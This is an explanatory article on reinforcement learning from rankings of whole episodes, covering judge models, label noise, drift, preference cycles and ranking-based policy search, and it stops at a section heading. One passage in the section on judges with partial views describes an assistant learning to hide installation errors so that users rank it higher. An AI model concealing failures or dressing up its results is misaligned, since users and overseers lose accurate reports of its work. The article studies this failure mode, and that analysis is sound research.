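# Learning policies from rankings of whole episodes

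## What it means to learn from ranked episodes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by attempting it many times and changing its behaviour according to how well the attempts went. The agent starts in some state of its environment, takes an action, arrives in a new state and acts again. It chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network whose parameters are adjusted during training. An episode is one complete run of the task from start to end, which many researchers call a "trajectory".

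In the standard setting the agent also receives a number after each action, the reward. For example, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) uses a small test problem called the mountain car. A car has to get out of a steep valley, which it can only do by rolling up one side and then the other until it has enough momentum. The state consists of the car's position and speed, and the actions are a few throttle settings. Each step brings a reward of -1 until the car is out, so an episode of 70 steps has a total reward, or return, of -70. Cheng and colleagues counted a policy as good enough if it needed fewer than 75 steps.

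They also added random noise to the throttle, so that the same policy could do better in one episode than in the next. For this reason the aim of training is to maximise the expected return, i.e., the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce:

expected return = average of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step and r_H the reward at the last. (Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that early success counts for more.)

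All of this requires somebody to supply the numbers. When an agent learns from ranked episodes, a judge (a person or a language model) instead orders complete episodes from better to worse. If there is a return at all, the judge's ordering presumably follows it, but the learner never sees it.

### From a reward at every step to a single comparison

Suppose a policy attempts the same task four times and produces episodes A, B, C and D, with hidden returns of 9, 8, 2 and 1. These episodes form a group, which is a set of episodes from the same task or starting state that a judge ranks together. The learner receives only the order of these four, A over B over C over D. A judge could have given it more or less information than this.

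| Feedback | What the learner receives |
|---|---|
| A reward at every step | The reward of each action in each episode, adding up to 9, 8, 2 and 1 |
| One score per episode | 9, 8, 2, 1 |
| A rating class | Good, good, poor, poor |
| A full ranking | A over B over C over D |
| The best two in order | A over B, and both over C and D |
| One comparison | For instance, B over C |

The feedback at the top of the table, a number for every step, is the hardest to collect. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, where a person would have to score every manoeuvre in every situation the car encounters, and might well refuse. Its other example is a software interface that learns from its users, where constant questions could make them more negative about the interface. The paper proposes asking only for the total,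 once per episode.

An episode's total score does not determine the reward at each step. If a two-step episode scores 5, the rewards may have been 5 and 0, or 2 and 3. But the learner still knows which states and actions each episode contained, and Efroni and colleagues use least squares, a standard fitting method, to estimate the reward for each action in each state from many totals. One could work out a shop's prices in the same way, given enough bills that list the goods and the total. They prove that the learner's regret, meaning its accumulated shortfall against the best possible policy, then grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

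Rating classes show which outcomes are better, but not by how much. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) uses chess as an example. Commentators mark moves on a six-step scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. They also grade positions, which in effect grades the whole sequence of moves that led there. "White has the upper hand" is preferable to "White is better", the next grade down, but you can't tell from either grade what share of games White will go on to win.

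Whether rating classes are more informative than a full ranking is debatable. In the example, the classes show that A and B are both good, which can't be inferred from the ranking, but they omit that A is better than B, which the ranking shows. The classes have the advantage of meaning the same thing from one group to the next.

Below the full ranking, the judge orders only some of the episodes. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, give the general definition. In an (m,k) ranking the judge sees m episodes and returns the best k of them in order. If R stands for the hidden return and i₁ to i_k for the chosen episodes, then

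R(i₁) ≥ R(i₂) ≥ … ≥ R(i_k) ≥ R(j) for every episode j left out.

In an (m,k) ranking, a judge sees m episodes and names the best k in order, leaving the order of the rest unknown. Ranking all of four episodes gives a (4,4) ranking, naming the best two in order gives a (4,2) ranking, and choosing the better of two episodes gives a (2,1) ranking. Tang and colleagues state the definition for a quantity to be minimized, so their inequalities are reversed from those for a quantity to be maximized. They used (5,5) rankings in their tests on simulated robots.

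Any such ranking breaks down into comparisons. The best episode beats the m − 1 others, the next best beats the m − 2 that remain, and so on down to the k-th, which beats m − k. The total is km − (k² + k)/2. For the four episodes, a full ranking gives six comparisons, the best two in order give five, and the single best gives three. The comparisons are not independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, comparing A with C adds nothing. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but four episodes have only 24 possible orders.

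The least informative feedback gives a learner one bit at a time, the result of one comparison between two episodes. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) show in *Dueling RL* that this can be enough to learn from. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the length of training, the same rate that Efroni and colleagues obtain from numeric totals. The result covers an idealised case in which the learner already knows how the environment responds to its actions and the judge's choices follow a formula of a known type (a link function).

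### Why a pass mark is not a ranking

A mark of success or failure carries one bit, as a single comparison does, but it is absolute, because the judge holds one episode against a fixed standard and not against another episode. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study a learner that receives one such mark at the end of each episode. They argue that with self-driving cars and robots it is easier to call a complete run good or bad than to reward each step. They too prove that learning is possible, provided that the marks follow a statistical model of a known form.

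With a pass mark of 5, the four episodes are labeled pass, pass, fail, fail. These labels separate B from C but no longer show that A is better than B. The difference between pass/fail labels and rankings matters most when the episodes are all bad or all good. If all four fail, the labels give no basis for choosing between them, while a ranking still identifies the least bad. If all four are excellent, a ranking still puts one last, without indicating that nothing was wrong with it.

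Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They count comparisons and rankings as preference-based reinforcement learning, the older name for learning from relative judgements, but not good-or-bad marks or numeric scores. They use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as the wider term for all of these, though they acknowledge that other authors use the two names interchangeably.

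### Reward models, and names that mislead

A reward model is a network trained on a judge's comparisons to output a numeric reward for any episode. This reward then replaces the judge while the policy learns in the ordinary way. Methods that learn directly from rankings update the policy from the ordering itself, without this network.

A method's name is a poor guide to which of these things it does. The RecGPT Team's *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that recommends goods on the shopping platform Taobao, and calls one stage of its training "reinforcement learning from ranking feedback". "Ranking" here refers to the platform's ranking model, whose scores govern which items users see. Each output of the language model is a list of product tags. The system retrieves items that match the tags, and the ranking model scores them. The reward is the average of the 100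 highest scores, provided the output also passes thresholds for quality, diversity and length. The system doesn't rank the outputs against each other, and each would get the same reward if it were the only one in its group, so in the terms used above, this is one score per episode.

The team made the change because of a problem with its previous system, which rewarded an output for the share of a user's actual choices it recovered. All the outputs in a group could get the same reward, which gave the learner no signal. A finer-grained number breaks such ties. An ordering would too, but the team did not use one.

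Paper titles can mislead in the same way. Efroni and colleagues use "trajectory feedback" to mean a number, while the "trajectory preferences" in the subtitle of *Dueling RL* are comparisons.

### Origins, 2011 to 2014

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. One was a French team working on swarm robotics, the control of large numbers of simple robots. As Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag explain in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), the desired behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole, so an expert can hardly demonstrate what one robot should do. But she can watch a robot and tell whether it did better than before. In their method, the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot updates its estimate of what she values and searches for a new policy to demonstrate.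 Because the expert's patience is limited, they aimed for a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings in total.

This early method is closer to learning a reward model than to using the ordering directly. Akrour and colleagues described each demonstration by the share of time the robot spent in each of a set of typical sensor and motor readings. They then fitted a weight to each reading so that the weighted sums ranked the demonstrations in the expert's order. The robot optimised its policy to maximise this sum, which served as an estimate of the return.

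The other group, in Germany, started from an objection to numeric rewards. Cheng and colleagues gave the example of a 2009 simulation of cancer treatment whose designers had assigned a reward of -60 to the patient's death. It is unclear why the value should be -60 rather than -50 or -600. The full reward function needed four thresholds and eight such values, and according to Fürnkranz and colleagues, its designers noticed that these choices strongly influenced the results. Similarly, in football, a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much.

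Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore replaced the numbers with an order on complete treatments. A treatment that the patient survives ranks above one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, one counts as better if it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. If toxicity favours one treatment and tumour size the other, or if the patient dies in both, the two are incomparable. This order is partial, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked, whereas any two returns can be compared because they are numbers.

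To learn from the rankings, the learner took a simulated patient in a given state, tried two doses, simulated the rest of the treatment ten times for each and compared the results pair by pair. If one dose won significantly more often, the learner recorded it as preferable in that state. On 200 new simulated patients, the resulting policy had a lower death rate than any of four fixed doses or a random choice of dose. The test supports the claim that good decisions do not require specifying how much toxicity is worth a given reduction in tumour size. It is weaker evidence about human judges, because the comparisons were made by a rule applied without error to a simulation, and the simulation did not model a specific cancer.

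The French team used rankings of whole behaviours to learn about whole behaviours, while the German team compared complete episodes to find out which single action was better in a given state. The German team's method requires many restarts from the same state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible outside one.

The French team then worked on reducing the judge's workload. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the agent selects the demonstrations whose ranking it expects to gain most from, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on the mountain car and on a cancer simulation. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) ordered ways of teaching an agent by the expertise they require. Assigning a reward to every state requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's own attempt, and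 ranking two attempts. They called the value placed on a patient's death "fairly arbitrary" and added that its effect on the learned policy is hard to establish except by trial and error.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives a further reason to avoid hand-made rewards. The choice of reward function affects both what the agent learns and how fast it learns, so a designer has to get both right. Most later work nonetheless returned to numerical rewards, now supplied by a reward model. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, changing a policy directly from human feedback was rare for a long time, and interest revived only recently, mainly in the training of language models.

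## What must be assumed about the judge

An agent can learn from rankings only if the judge's order depends in some regular way on how good the episodes are. Most methods assume that a hidden return exists and guides the judge's choices, that the judge's mistakes have a known pattern, and that the judge's standard stays the same during training. They also assume that the judge sees everything that matters in an episode and that preferences are transitive, so a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Neither people nor language models satisfy all of these assumptions perfectly, and the effect on training ranges from minor to ruinous depending on which ones fail.

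### How a hidden return becomes a choice

The simplest assumption is that the judge always ranks the episode with the higher return first. Tang and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the judge ranks whole policies by their expected return without error. Zhang and Ying (2024) point out in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* that this does not fit a judge who watches episodes. Even someone who never misjudges an episode will sometimes favour the worse policy, because a good policy can have a bad run.

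Judges also misjudge the episodes themselves, mostly when two of them are close. A link function F describes how often this happens:

P(judge prefers A to B) = F(R(A) − R(B))

R is the hidden return, as before. F rises with the gap in return and equals one half when the gap is zero.

Zhang and Ying explain where the usual link functions come from. Each judge attaches a value to each option, made up of a part that everyone shares and a private random part, and picks the option with the higher total. The shared part determines which option most people prefer, and the distribution of the private part determines how large the majority is. If the private part follows a normal distribution, F is the cumulative normal curve. This is the Thurstone model, which dates from the 1920s. If it follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, F is the logistic curve, and the result is the Bradley-Terry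 model:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 1 in return gives a 73% chance that the judge prefers the better episode, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In the group of four from the previous section, with returns of 9, 8, 2 and 1, the judge prefers A to B 73% of the time and A to C 99.9% of the time. Only the gap matters, so returns of 109 and 108 would also give 73%.

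The Thurstone model gives similar probabilities for close comparisons. If its scale is set so that a gap of 1 again gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 97%. The two models differ more on easy comparisons. At a gap of 5, a Bradley-Terry judge errs about once in 150 comparisons and a Thurstone judge about once in 1,000.

For whole rankings the standard choice is the Plackett-Luce model. The judge picks the best episode from the group with a probability that depends on its return, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, write it with a temperature τ that controls how erratic the judge is. With s(A) = e^(R(A)/τ), the probability of the order A, B, C, D is

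s(A)/(s(A)+s(B)+s(C)+s(D)) × s(B)/(s(B)+s(C)+s(D)) × s(C)/(s(C)+s(D))

For the group of four, the judge gives the true order with probability 0.73 × 0.997 × 0.73, or 53%, at a temperature of τ = 1. At τ = 0.1 the probability is more than 99.9%, and as τ approaches zero the ranking becomes error-free. With only two episodes and τ = 1, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

In this framework, a judge's mistakes are informative because their frequency depends on the gap between the two episodes' returns. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a proof that exact choice probabilities determine every episode's return up to one added constant. The section on size covers how much of this a learner can recover in practice. Recovery is harder where the curve relating the gap to the choice probability is flat. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*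 (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) applies the logistic link to the returns of whole episodes, where gaps can be large, and measures difficulty by the inverse of the curve's slope. That slope is 1/4 at a gap of zero and about 1/22,000 at a gap of 10, so a judge's answers hardly distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 11.

The link function can also be wrong. Bradley-Terry makes a testable prediction that if judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they prefer A to C 88% of the time. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the model holds exactly when each option has a positive score such that the odds of preferring one option to another equal the ratio of their scores. If the data break this condition, fitting the model still produces the returns whose predicted probabilities come closest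 to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The same judge can therefore seem to hold different values depending on which pairs are shown. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) offers a partial remedy, an alternating procedure that learns the link function from the data along with the returns and requires only that the function rise.

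### Which mistakes do harm

A method that uses only the order does not need the exact curve, but it still depends on where the judge makes mistakes. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) analyses an update that weights each episode by its wins minus its losses against the rest of the group, divided by the number of opponents. The policy moves towards the actions in episodes with positive weights and away from the actions in episodes with negative weights.

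Suppose the judge reverses the true order of two episodes with probability q < 1/2. The better episode gets +1 with probability 1 − q and −1 with probability q, so its average result is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

If the judge reverses each comparison, easy or hard, with the same probability e, the average result of each comparison is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The expected update is multiplied by the same factor and keeps its direction. At e = 25% it is half as long, but the individual results are still +1 or −1 and vary about as much as before, so the signal-to-noise ratio is halved. Because noise falls in proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, restoring that ratio takes roughly four times as many.

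Mistakes between nearly equal episodes have a different effect. The table gives expected weights for the group of four. In the last column, the judge errs only when comparing A with B or C with D, but it gets 40% of those comparisons wrong.

| Episode | Hidden return | No mistakes | 25% of all comparisons reversed | 40% reversed, near-ties only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
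| B | 8 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.60 |
| D | 1 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.73 |

Near-tie mistakes confuse A with B and C with D, where the order matters little. The average weight of the good pair stays at 0.67, whereas random reversals cut it to 0.33. Yu describes this as leaving the direction of the expected update intact, though strictly the update changes a little because it favours A over B less. The proof shows that the expected result never falls as the gap grows, so a better episode never gets a lower expected weight than a worse one.

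Yu also considers position bias, where the judge sometimes names whichever episode came first regardless of quality. If the order is random, the bias cancels out on average, and Yu concludes that the expected update does not change. This seems right for the update's direction but not for its length. If the judge answers by position half the time, only the other half of the answers carry information, so the update halves, just as it does with 25% random reversals. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that mistakes which depend on the order of a pair reduce to mistakes at a uniform rate. If the order isn't random, for example because the newest policy's episode always comes first, the bias no longer cancels out.

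Yu tested these cases on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with eight episodes per group and ten training runs per condition. The simulator supplied the true order, and Yu then corrupted about 25% of the labels in different ways.

| Type of mistake | Final return |
|---|---|
| None | 262 ± 4 |
| Random reversals | 70 ± 79 |
| Near-ties only | 258 ± 6 |
| Position bias | 250 ± 12 |
| Picks the first when unsure | 249 ± 10 |

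The derivation predicts the near-tie result. The position-bias result is harder to explain, because a shorter expected update should have done about as much harm as the random reversals did. Something besides the average update must be involved, possibly how mistakes are distributed across a group.

Two other results limit how far the experiment generalises. Yu also trained a version with a critic, a network that predicts from the two situations alone which episode will do better, so that the update depends only on how far the outcome differs from the prediction. This version reached 259 under random reversals. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, it scored −86 without mistakes, −101 with random reversals, −142 with position bias and −177 when the judge picked the first option if unsure. The last two figures include one and two failed runs out of ten, respectively. The differences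 may be due to chance, but they are no evidence that position bias is harmless in general.

If more than half the labels are wrong, 1 − 2e is negative and the expected update points in the wrong direction. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the true reward in 55% of pairs in one dataset and 60% in another, both for a simulated robot hand. Some of those contradictions may be disagreements with the people who wrote the reward rather than mistakes. Either way, an agent that learned from these labels would tend to move away from what the reward favours.

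Fitting a reward model gives some protection against random mistakes because the network averages over many comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomly corrupting 25% of the training labels lowered reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, only from 0.843 to 0.804.

### When the standard moves

A ranking is unaffected by one common kind of drift, in which a judge becomes stricter towards all episodes by the same amount. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) documents such a change in people who compare two language models' answers and may vote that both are bad. Of eighteen unchanged models, seventeen received significantly more of these votes over time, and the average rise was 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend measured on other unchanged models reduced the rise to 0.19 points. An agent trained on these absolute votes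 would have been penalized more over time for the same answers, though people's choice of the better answer need not have changed.

Drift does more harm when the judge changes what counts as good. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) uses the term "criteria drift" for the way people grading a language model's outputs revise their criteria in response to the particular outputs they see. The authors doubt that more time would settle the criteria. In training, the policy keeps producing new kinds of episodes, so the criteria may well keep changing. This has little effect on a group ranked in one sitting, but any method that pools old and new comparisons, as reward models usually do, fits two standards at once.

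A language model used as a judge can change suddenly when its provider updates it. To detect this, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes setting aside a fixed set of human-labeled items before training and having the judge rescore them at intervals. Because the items and labels stay the same, any change in the scores comes from the judge.

Liu and colleagues study a judge that ranks actions by their current values, which may change from one round to the next. They prove that if the values can change arbitrarily fast and the judge is fairly accurate (a temperature of 0.1 or less), every learner has some sequence of values on which its average shortfall never shrinks. The proof constructs two sequences that produce the same rankings on average, so a learner that does well on one does badly on the other. Learning is possible if the total change grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

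### When the judge cannot see what matters

Lang and colleagues study a judge who sees only part of each episode and ranks them by what probably happened. In their example, an assistant installs software for a user and can hide error messages. When no error appears, the user cannot know whether the assistant left the system alone or concealed a failed installation. If the user tends to be optimistic, hiding errors leads to higher rankings, so the assistant learns to do it.

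Even with unlimited comparisons, training provably finds the policy that looks best to the judge. If the judge's view of each situation is fixed and that policy is not truly optimal, the policy must make its results look better than they are, give up actual return to make a good impression (for example, by filling the log with needless detail), or both. The proof concerns training with a reward model, but a method that learns directly from the rankings receives the same misleading rankings. A designer who knows exactly how the judge fills in what it can't see can sometimes correct for this. In other cases, several different returns fit the same feedback.

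This happened by accident in Yu's work. The lander now had to come down on the left half of the pad, and the judge was a language model that read text descriptions of the episodes. In a check before training, the judge chose the left landing in 98% of pairs with one landing on each side. In all five training runs, the lander then crashed in every episode. Early in training, nearly every comparison is between two crashes. The descriptions left out the craft's speed and whether its legs touched the ground, so the judge could not tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

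With that information added, 99% of the episodes that did not crash ended on the left, but only 27% landed, compared with 92% when the labels came from the true objective. The judge was still close to guessing when it compared crashes of similar quality. Mistakes on near-ties do little harm when most pairs are not close, but here most of the pairs the judge ranked were near-ties.

### Preferences that run in a circle

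All of this still supposes one hidden return behind the judge's choices. Three judges, each perfectly consistent, are enough to break that assumption:

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, but no return can fit all three, because it would need R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A).

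A reward model trained on these votes still outputs a number for each option. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry returns are equal, and small training errors determine which option the policy chooses. If the data contain more comparisons of A with B than of either other pair, A gets the highest return, although most judges prefer C to A.

The trouble is worst when no option beats all the others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if no option wins a majority against each of the others, the preferences must contain a cycle. The learner can still have a clear target when there is a cycle, since A might beat every other option while the options below it form the cycle. Such targets can be rare. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) compared ways of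 ranking web search results and found that the chance that one beat all the others dropped quickly as they added more.

Learning a return for each group of judges would require identifying the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two options cannot reveal the different types of judge in a mixed population, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary.

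### Learning without a hidden return

Dudík and colleagues keep the comparisons and drop the return. They look for a mixture of options, chosen at random with fixed probabilities, that wins at least half its comparisons against any single option. They call it the von Neumann winner. If P(a, b) is the expected result of a against b, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, the probabilities w(a) must satisfy

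Σ w(a) · P(a, b) ≥ 0 for every option b, summing over a.

For the three judges, the answer is to choose A, B and C a third of the time each. Against A, this mixture ties when it draws A, loses two to one when it draws B and wins two to one when it draws C, so its average margin is zero. The same holds against B and C.

A von Neumann winner always exists. If two players each pick an option and the judges decide the winner, the game treats both players alike, so neither can have an advantage. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a random strategy that at least breaks even against any other. If one option beats all the others, that option is the von Neumann winner.

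The von Neumann winner also avoids a flaw in simpler rules, such as choosing the option with the most wins. If an exact copy of A is added to the example, C beats two options and every other option beats only one, so C becomes the winner although nobody's opinion has changed. The von Neumann winner splits A's one-third share between the two copies. In practice the mixtures are small. In more than a million sets of preferences that Dudík and colleagues drew from web search data, none needed more than five options, and most needed one or three.

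Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this into a training method called self-play preference optimisation. Finding the winner normally means training two policies against each other, which tends to be unstable. They prove that training one policy against itself is enough, because the game is the same from both sides. Each new episode is compared with a stored set of 10 to 100 recent episodes from the same agent, and its reward is its win rate, here wins minus losses. The method divides this reward equally among the steps and passes it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

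In one test, three groups of judges each had consistent preferences, but their combined preferences were circular. Self-play came very close to the exact mixture for many group sizes, while the policy trained with a reward model typically settled on a single option. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot's episode lost to any episode that ended slightly further round a circle, and the robot learned to keep circling.

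The method also has drawbacks. There is no longer a single best behaviour, and whichever option the mixture draws in the three-judge example, two of the judges would have preferred a particular alternative. The guarantee covers the average of all the policies during training, not the last one, so Swamy and colleagues keep whichever policy does best in a separate check. Self-play has no reward model to average out mistakes, and when the experimenters reversed labels at random, it matched the reward-model method on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A win rate also ignores the size of wins and losses, which matters when outcomes are partly luck. When each prompt is different, as with language models, the agent must produce at least two answers to every prompt before either can have a score, whereas a reward model can score a single answer.

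## Changing the policy at random and ranking the results

Self-play passes its win rates to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which works out which actions to make more likely. A simpler approach skips that step. It makes several copies of the policy, changes each copy's parameters slightly at random, runs an episode with each copy, and asks a judge to rank the episodes. It then moves the original policy's parameters towards those of the copies whose episodes ranked well.

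The episodes in a group now come from different policies, and their ranking serves as a ranking of those policies. Nobody has to work out which action caused a good result, because the program credits the whole change in parameters. The approach works even when nobody can calculate how a parameter affects behaviour. However, a single episode may misrepresent its policy, and a policy with many parameters can change in very many directions.

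### Evolutionary search

The oldest methods of this kind imitate natural selection. The best known is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It keeps a normal distribution over policy parameters, centred on its current guess at the best ones. In each round it draws candidate policies from the distribution, ranks them by return, and moves the centre to a weighted average of the better half, with the most weight on the best. It also stretches the distribution in directions that have recently brought improvement. A candidate's weight depends only on its rank, so returns of 9, 8, 2 and 1 lead to the same next round as returns of 900, 8, 2 and 1.

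Other evolution strategies weight each candidate by its return, so one episode with an extreme return can dominate the update. The usual remedy is rank-based fitness shaping ("fitness" is the evolutionary word for return), which replaces each return with a fixed weight for its rank. Researchers sometimes used only the ranking even when they had the returns, because it made training more stable.

Even with a ranking of episodes, a method must decide how many episodes to run with each candidate. Preference-based racing, a technique from 2014, runs several episodes with each candidate and counts how often one candidate's episodes beat another's. It puts a confidence interval around each win rate and stops comparing a pair once the interval excludes one half. By the standard bound, at 95% confidence for a single pair, 12 episodes from each candidate are enough if one of them wins 90% of the time,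 but about 740 are needed if it wins only 55% of the time. The implementation allowed at most 100 episodes per candidate, so pairs that close would usually remain undecided.

Racing also has to deal with cycles, which can arise even when a single judge ranks every episode correctly. Suppose three policies each produce one of three returns with equal probability:

| Policy | Possible returns | Average |
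|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each in five of the nine possible pairings. Because such cycles can occur, the racing method scores each candidate by the number of others it beats. With high probability, the candidates it selects either all come from the smallest set whose members each beat every candidate outside it, or include that whole set.

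### A step from a ranking

Tang and colleagues wanted a method with a proof that it converges, which heuristics such as CMA-ES often lack. Their ZO-RankSGD is a zeroth-order method, meaning that it uses results at chosen points and never a derivative. One round has five steps:

1. Draw m random perturbations, ξ₁ to ξ_m. Each is a list of d numbers from a normal distribution, where d is the number of parameters in the policy.
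2. Build m altered policies by adding μ times each perturbation to the current parameters. The constant μ sets how far the altered policies lie from the current one.
3. Run the altered policies and obtain an (m,k) ranking.
4. Treat the ranking as a graph, with a point for each policy and an arrow for each win that the ranking implies. For every arrow, subtract the loser's perturbation from the winner's, and average the results.
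5. Move the current parameters by η times this average, where η is the step size.

In symbols, with E for the set of arrows and |E| for their number:

new parameters = old parameters + η · (1/|E|) · Σ (ξ_better − ξ_worse)

(The paper minimises a cost, so it averages worse minus better and steps the opposite way, which comes to the same thing.)

Take a policy with just two parameters and four altered copies, which the judge ranks A, B, C, D.

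| Policy | Change to parameter 1 | Change to parameter 2 | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.2 | +0.3 | +3 |
| B | +0.5 | −0.8 | +1 |
| C | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1 |
| D | −1.1 | −0.3 | −3 |

The sum adds each perturbation once for every win and subtracts it once for every loss, so its weight is its wins minus its losses. For the first parameter, the sum is 3 × 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 3 × 1.1 = 7.8, and dividing by the six arrows gives 1.30. The same calculation gives 0.07 for the second parameter. The two better policies both raised the first parameter and the two worse ones both lowered it, while the changes to the second parameter show no clear pattern. The weights are the same as in Yu's update up to a constant factor, but here they apply to perturbations instead of actions.

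If the judge names only the best two in order, C and D each have two losses and no known result against each other. The weights become 3, 1, −2 and −2, and the update becomes 1.42 and −0.10.

The update works because the expected return changes almost linearly with small changes in the parameters. Of two altered policies, the better one is nearly always further along the gradient, the direction of steepest ascent, so the winner's perturbation minus the loser's has a component in that direction. The rest of the difference is random and perpendicular to the gradient, and it tends to cancel out over many comparisons.

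Tang and colleagues prove that after T rounds the smallest gradient reached is at most of order √(d/T), where d is the number of policy parameters. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds, and keeping it the same with twice as many parameters takes twice as many. A policy with zero gradient may not be the best possible, since larger changes could still improve it even if no small change does. The proof assumes a smooth objective and rankings without mistakes.

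A smaller μ makes the objective closer to linear over the range of the changes, but if μ is too small, a person can't tell the altered policies apart. The paper therefore recommends the smallest μ at which the judge can still distinguish them. Because the learner has no return to show whether training is making progress, the judge can compare the current policy with several new ones at different distances along the update. The best of these becomes the next policy, and if the current one wins, the step has failed. The same procedure works outside reinforcement learning, and the researchers also used it to improve generated images that they ranked themselves.

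### Ten in order or the best of a hundred

Ranking the best k of m policies in order implies km − (k² + k)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a full ranking of ten policies implies 45 and picking the best of 100 implies 99. Yet Tang and colleagues found that the full ranking of ten worked better on two standard test functions with 100 parameters.

Comparisons that share a policy also share its random perturbation. When the judge only picks the best of 100, the winner appears in all 99 comparisons, so its whole perturbation goes into the update, including the parts that had nothing to do with winning. When the judge ranks ten policies from best to worst, only 36% of the pairs of comparisons have a policy in common. The noise in the update has one part that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows and another that depends on this overlap. As the number of episodes grows, the overlap falls only to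 1/k, where k is the number of episodes the judge puts in order, so the judge must order more of them to reduce it further.

One can also calculate how many independent comparisons each ranking is worth, assuming a steady slope, many parameters and no mistakes by the judge.

| Feedback | Episodes | Comparisons implied | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
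| All 5 in order | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 99 | 10 |
| All 10 in order | 10 | 45 | 12 |
| All 100 in order | 100 | 4,950 | 147 |

By this measure the ranking of ten is only slightly better than the best of 100, but it also needs only a tenth of the episodes. The bound in the paper makes the difference look larger because it doesn't account for the winner of 100 usually lying further uphill than the winner of a pair.

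### Three robots, five episodes at a time

Tang and colleagues then trained policies for three robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: an arm that reaches for a target, a jointed swimmer and a two-legged runner called Half Cheetah. In each round the simulator ranked five episodes by their true return. CMA-ES received the same rankings, and a third method, ZO-SGD, received the five returns as numbers.

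ZO-RankSGD did much better than CMA-ES on all three robots and about as well as ZO-SGD, so on these tasks the learner lost little by receiving a ranking instead of numbers. The policies were very simple, however. Each action was a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings, with 24, 18 and 108 parameters for the arm, the swimmer and the runner. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to CMA-ES, which had only five candidates per round. Its usual default for policies of this size is 12 to 18, and five give it little information for reshaping its cloud of candidates.

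ZO-RankSGD beat SCOBO, a method that uses only pairwise comparisons, when each round had five policies, enough for SCOBO to make four independent comparisons. It lost when each round had 11 policies and SCOBO could make ten. Both results fit the calculation above, in which a ranking of five is worth five comparisons.

The judge in these tests made no mistakes. In a separate test on the two standard functions, the researchers added random noise to the values before ranking them. ZO-RankSGD still did about as well as the method that used the noisy values directly, and better on one of the functions. The researchers have no theory for this case.

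### When the better policy has a bad run

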